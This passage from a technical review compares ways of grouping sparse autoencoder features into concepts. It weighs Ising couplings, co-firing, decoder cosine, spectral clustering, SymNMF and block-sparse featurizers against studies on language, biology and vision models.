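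The test was also easy in two respects. By the same count, the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so the shapes were not in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' own definition. And the four shapes in each data point were chosen at random, so no shared topics linked the features of different shapes. The test therefore shows that couplings can recover groups, but it doesn't show that they remove indirect links, which was the reason for using them.

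### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of the language model and examined nine concepts, including temperature, colours, days, years and political bias. Reconstructions kept improving after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions a concept needed. Individual features responded to limited, overlapping ranges, and the couplings had mixed signs. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

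*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives some independent support for the claim that SAEs divide continuous structures among many features. On a circle and a helix, three common SAE designs learned features that each responded to only part of the shape. The paper doesn't test whether Ising couplings can regroup those features.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the different SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but the firing patterns on inputs from a single concept matched strongly. As with SAEs trained from different seeds, the group seems more stable than its members. But the researchers chose the inputs using known concepts, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find the same groups in each SAE.

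The unsupervised search used an SAE with 32,768 features, 64 of them active per token on average. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. These examples show that the method can find meaningful groups, but they don't show how many of its groups are meaningful.

### Five affinities on nine features

Bhalla and colleagues compared five affinities on three features each for colours, days and temperature. A good affinity should give three blocks, with high values within each concept and low values between concepts:

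| Affinity | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Direct dependence in firing | Clear blocks |
| Conditional co-firing | Share of one feature's firings in which the other also fires | Clear blocks |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint firing relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Pearson correlation | Firing strengths | No clear blocks |
| Decoder cosine | Directions | No clear blocks |

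The comparison covers only nine features, which form 36 pairs. A random division into three groups of three would be right one time in 280, so two successes are unlikely to be luck. But the comparison doesn't show how well the affinities work among 32,768 features, where each concept has thousands of possible false neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues also judged the blocks from heatmaps, without a numerical score.

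Despite its name, conditional co-firing doesn't hold the other features constant, so it includes indirect links through shared topics. Since it did about as well as the Ising couplings, the comparison gives no evidence that removing indirect links helped. Conditional co-firing is also much easier to compute.

The choice of features may have put cosine at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues seem to have selected the features with a greedy search, which repeatedly picks the decoder direction that explains the most remaining variation and subtracts its contribution. This favours features with different directions, even within one concept.

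No close replication has settled the matter. In the nearest study, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared token graphs with decoder cosine, but they tested neither Ising couplings nor conditional co-firing. Later work has not converged on Ising couplings. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues grouped features to predict the effects of training using mutual information, which also includes indirect links.

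### Spectral clustering of absolute couplings

In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues say that spectral clustering of the absolute couplings finds well-defined groups under capture and shattering, but not under dilution. They didn't test this. Their pipeline instead used the Louvain method, which doesn't use the Laplacian's eigenvectors, and they then checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation in each group's firing strengths.

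The signs of the couplings alone can't justify the claim, because taking absolute values removes them. If all couplings between groups are zero and each group is connected through its non-zero couplings, the groups are exact components in all three regimes.

Dilution could still make the groups harder to find by weakening their internal links. Take two groups of 12 features, with the same weight w between every pair from different groups. If all pairs within a group have weight 1, the second eigenvector separates the groups as long as w is below 1. If each group is instead arranged in a circle, and each feature links within its group only to the two nearest features on each side, w must be below about 0.11. Above that, the second eigenvector splits a circle in half. Features that respond to several concepts also make the groups harder to separate, because they add strong links between groups.

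The synthetic results also suggest that spectral clustering would not reliably find groups in SAEs with few active features. These SAEs shattered shapes across unrelated sets of features, and the coupling table had only weak blocks. This differs from the clean shattering in the definition, where each feature belongs to a single shape.

### The case for decoder directions

The main theoretical objection to cosine is strongest under capture, because the features that span a concept's subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and a cosine graph then has almost no edges between them. But when many features cover a curve, neighbouring ones often have similar directions, which is how Engels and colleagues could find the weekday circle. The best affinity may therefore depend on how the SAE has represented the concept.

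Zhang and Wang defend decoder cosine for the narrower purpose of measuring redundancy. They argue that the encoder mainly controls when a feature fires, while the decoder determines what it adds to the model's activations. Cosine similarity between decoders is therefore a sensible way to find features with similar effects, such as those for "the" and "whose", but it doesn't show that they represent one concept.

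Cosine similarity also takes little compute, since it needs only the SAE's weights, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes. But it doesn't account for when features fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an SAE learns a correct decoder direction but the feature almost never fires because TopK selects other features instead.

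*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* provides the best evidence that directions contain information about groups. In a small model trained on data with five known components, grouping decoder directions by shared subspace helped recover all five. In Gemma 2 9B, 13 groups passed a geometric screening, compared with three when the features were randomly divided into groups of the same sizes.

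Another test measured whether position within a group's geometry predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three random ones did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Steering was less informative, because the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones.

Co-firing can reveal groups of features that are hard to see from the average cosine between them. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. The average absolute cosine between features was below 0.041 in every layer, not far above the 0.024 expected for random directions. Applying the Leiden method to the pointwise mutual information of co-firing still gave 141 groups across 18 layers, many with a clear biological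 theme such as cell division or immune signalling. However, a low average cosine doesn't rule out small groups with similar directions, and Kendiukhov did not cluster the features by cosine.

The same study shows why groups of features that fire together should be interpreted carefully. When Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that suppressed individual genes, only 3 of 48 regulatory genes produced responses specific to their known targets. The model seems to represent which genes are active together much better than which genes control others.

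### Overlapping and nested groups

Spectral clustering with k-means puts each feature in one group, but a feature for the last digit of a number could belong with both years and ages. Suppose A and B belong to one group, C and D to another, and X to both. If every pair that shares a group has an edge of weight 1, the graph is two triangles that meet at X. Its second eigenvector, in the order A, B, X, C, D, is proportional to (1, 1, 0, −1, −1). X is equally far from both groups, so k-means assigns it arbitrarily.

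Symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation (SymNMF) allows a feature to belong to more than one group. It approximates the similarity table by HH′, where H has one row per feature, one column per group and no negative entries. In the example, A and B have the row (1, 0), C and D have (0, 1), and X has (1, 1). Multiplying these rows reproduces every edge exactly. El Bouchattaoui recommends SymNMF or a related algorithm, SAAC, when the groups of variables behind a similarity table overlap. The user has to choose the number of groups, and some memberships may be wrong when the similarities are noisy.

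Varying the penalty on the inverse covariance can produce nested groups. Mazumder and Hastie proved that raising the penalty can split components but never merge parts of different ones. The components across all penalties therefore form a tree, in which a large group for code might divide into smaller groups for particular programming languages. The components at each level are exact, but the researcher still has to decide which levels are meaningful.

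Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary during training. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the directions into fixed blocks and allow only a few blocks to be active on each input. The directions in a block can then represent a concept together, so they don't need to be regrouped afterwards. In Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a block recovered known artificial shapes better than an equal number of the best directions from an ordinary SAE.

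In the image model DINOv3, blocks of up to 16 dimensions typically used only two to four. One block represented arches, with different positions for the base and the top. Several blocks can be active on one image, so an input can have several labels, but each direction belongs to a single block. The published tests cover image models, and Fel and colleagues expect other kinds of model to need their own variants.
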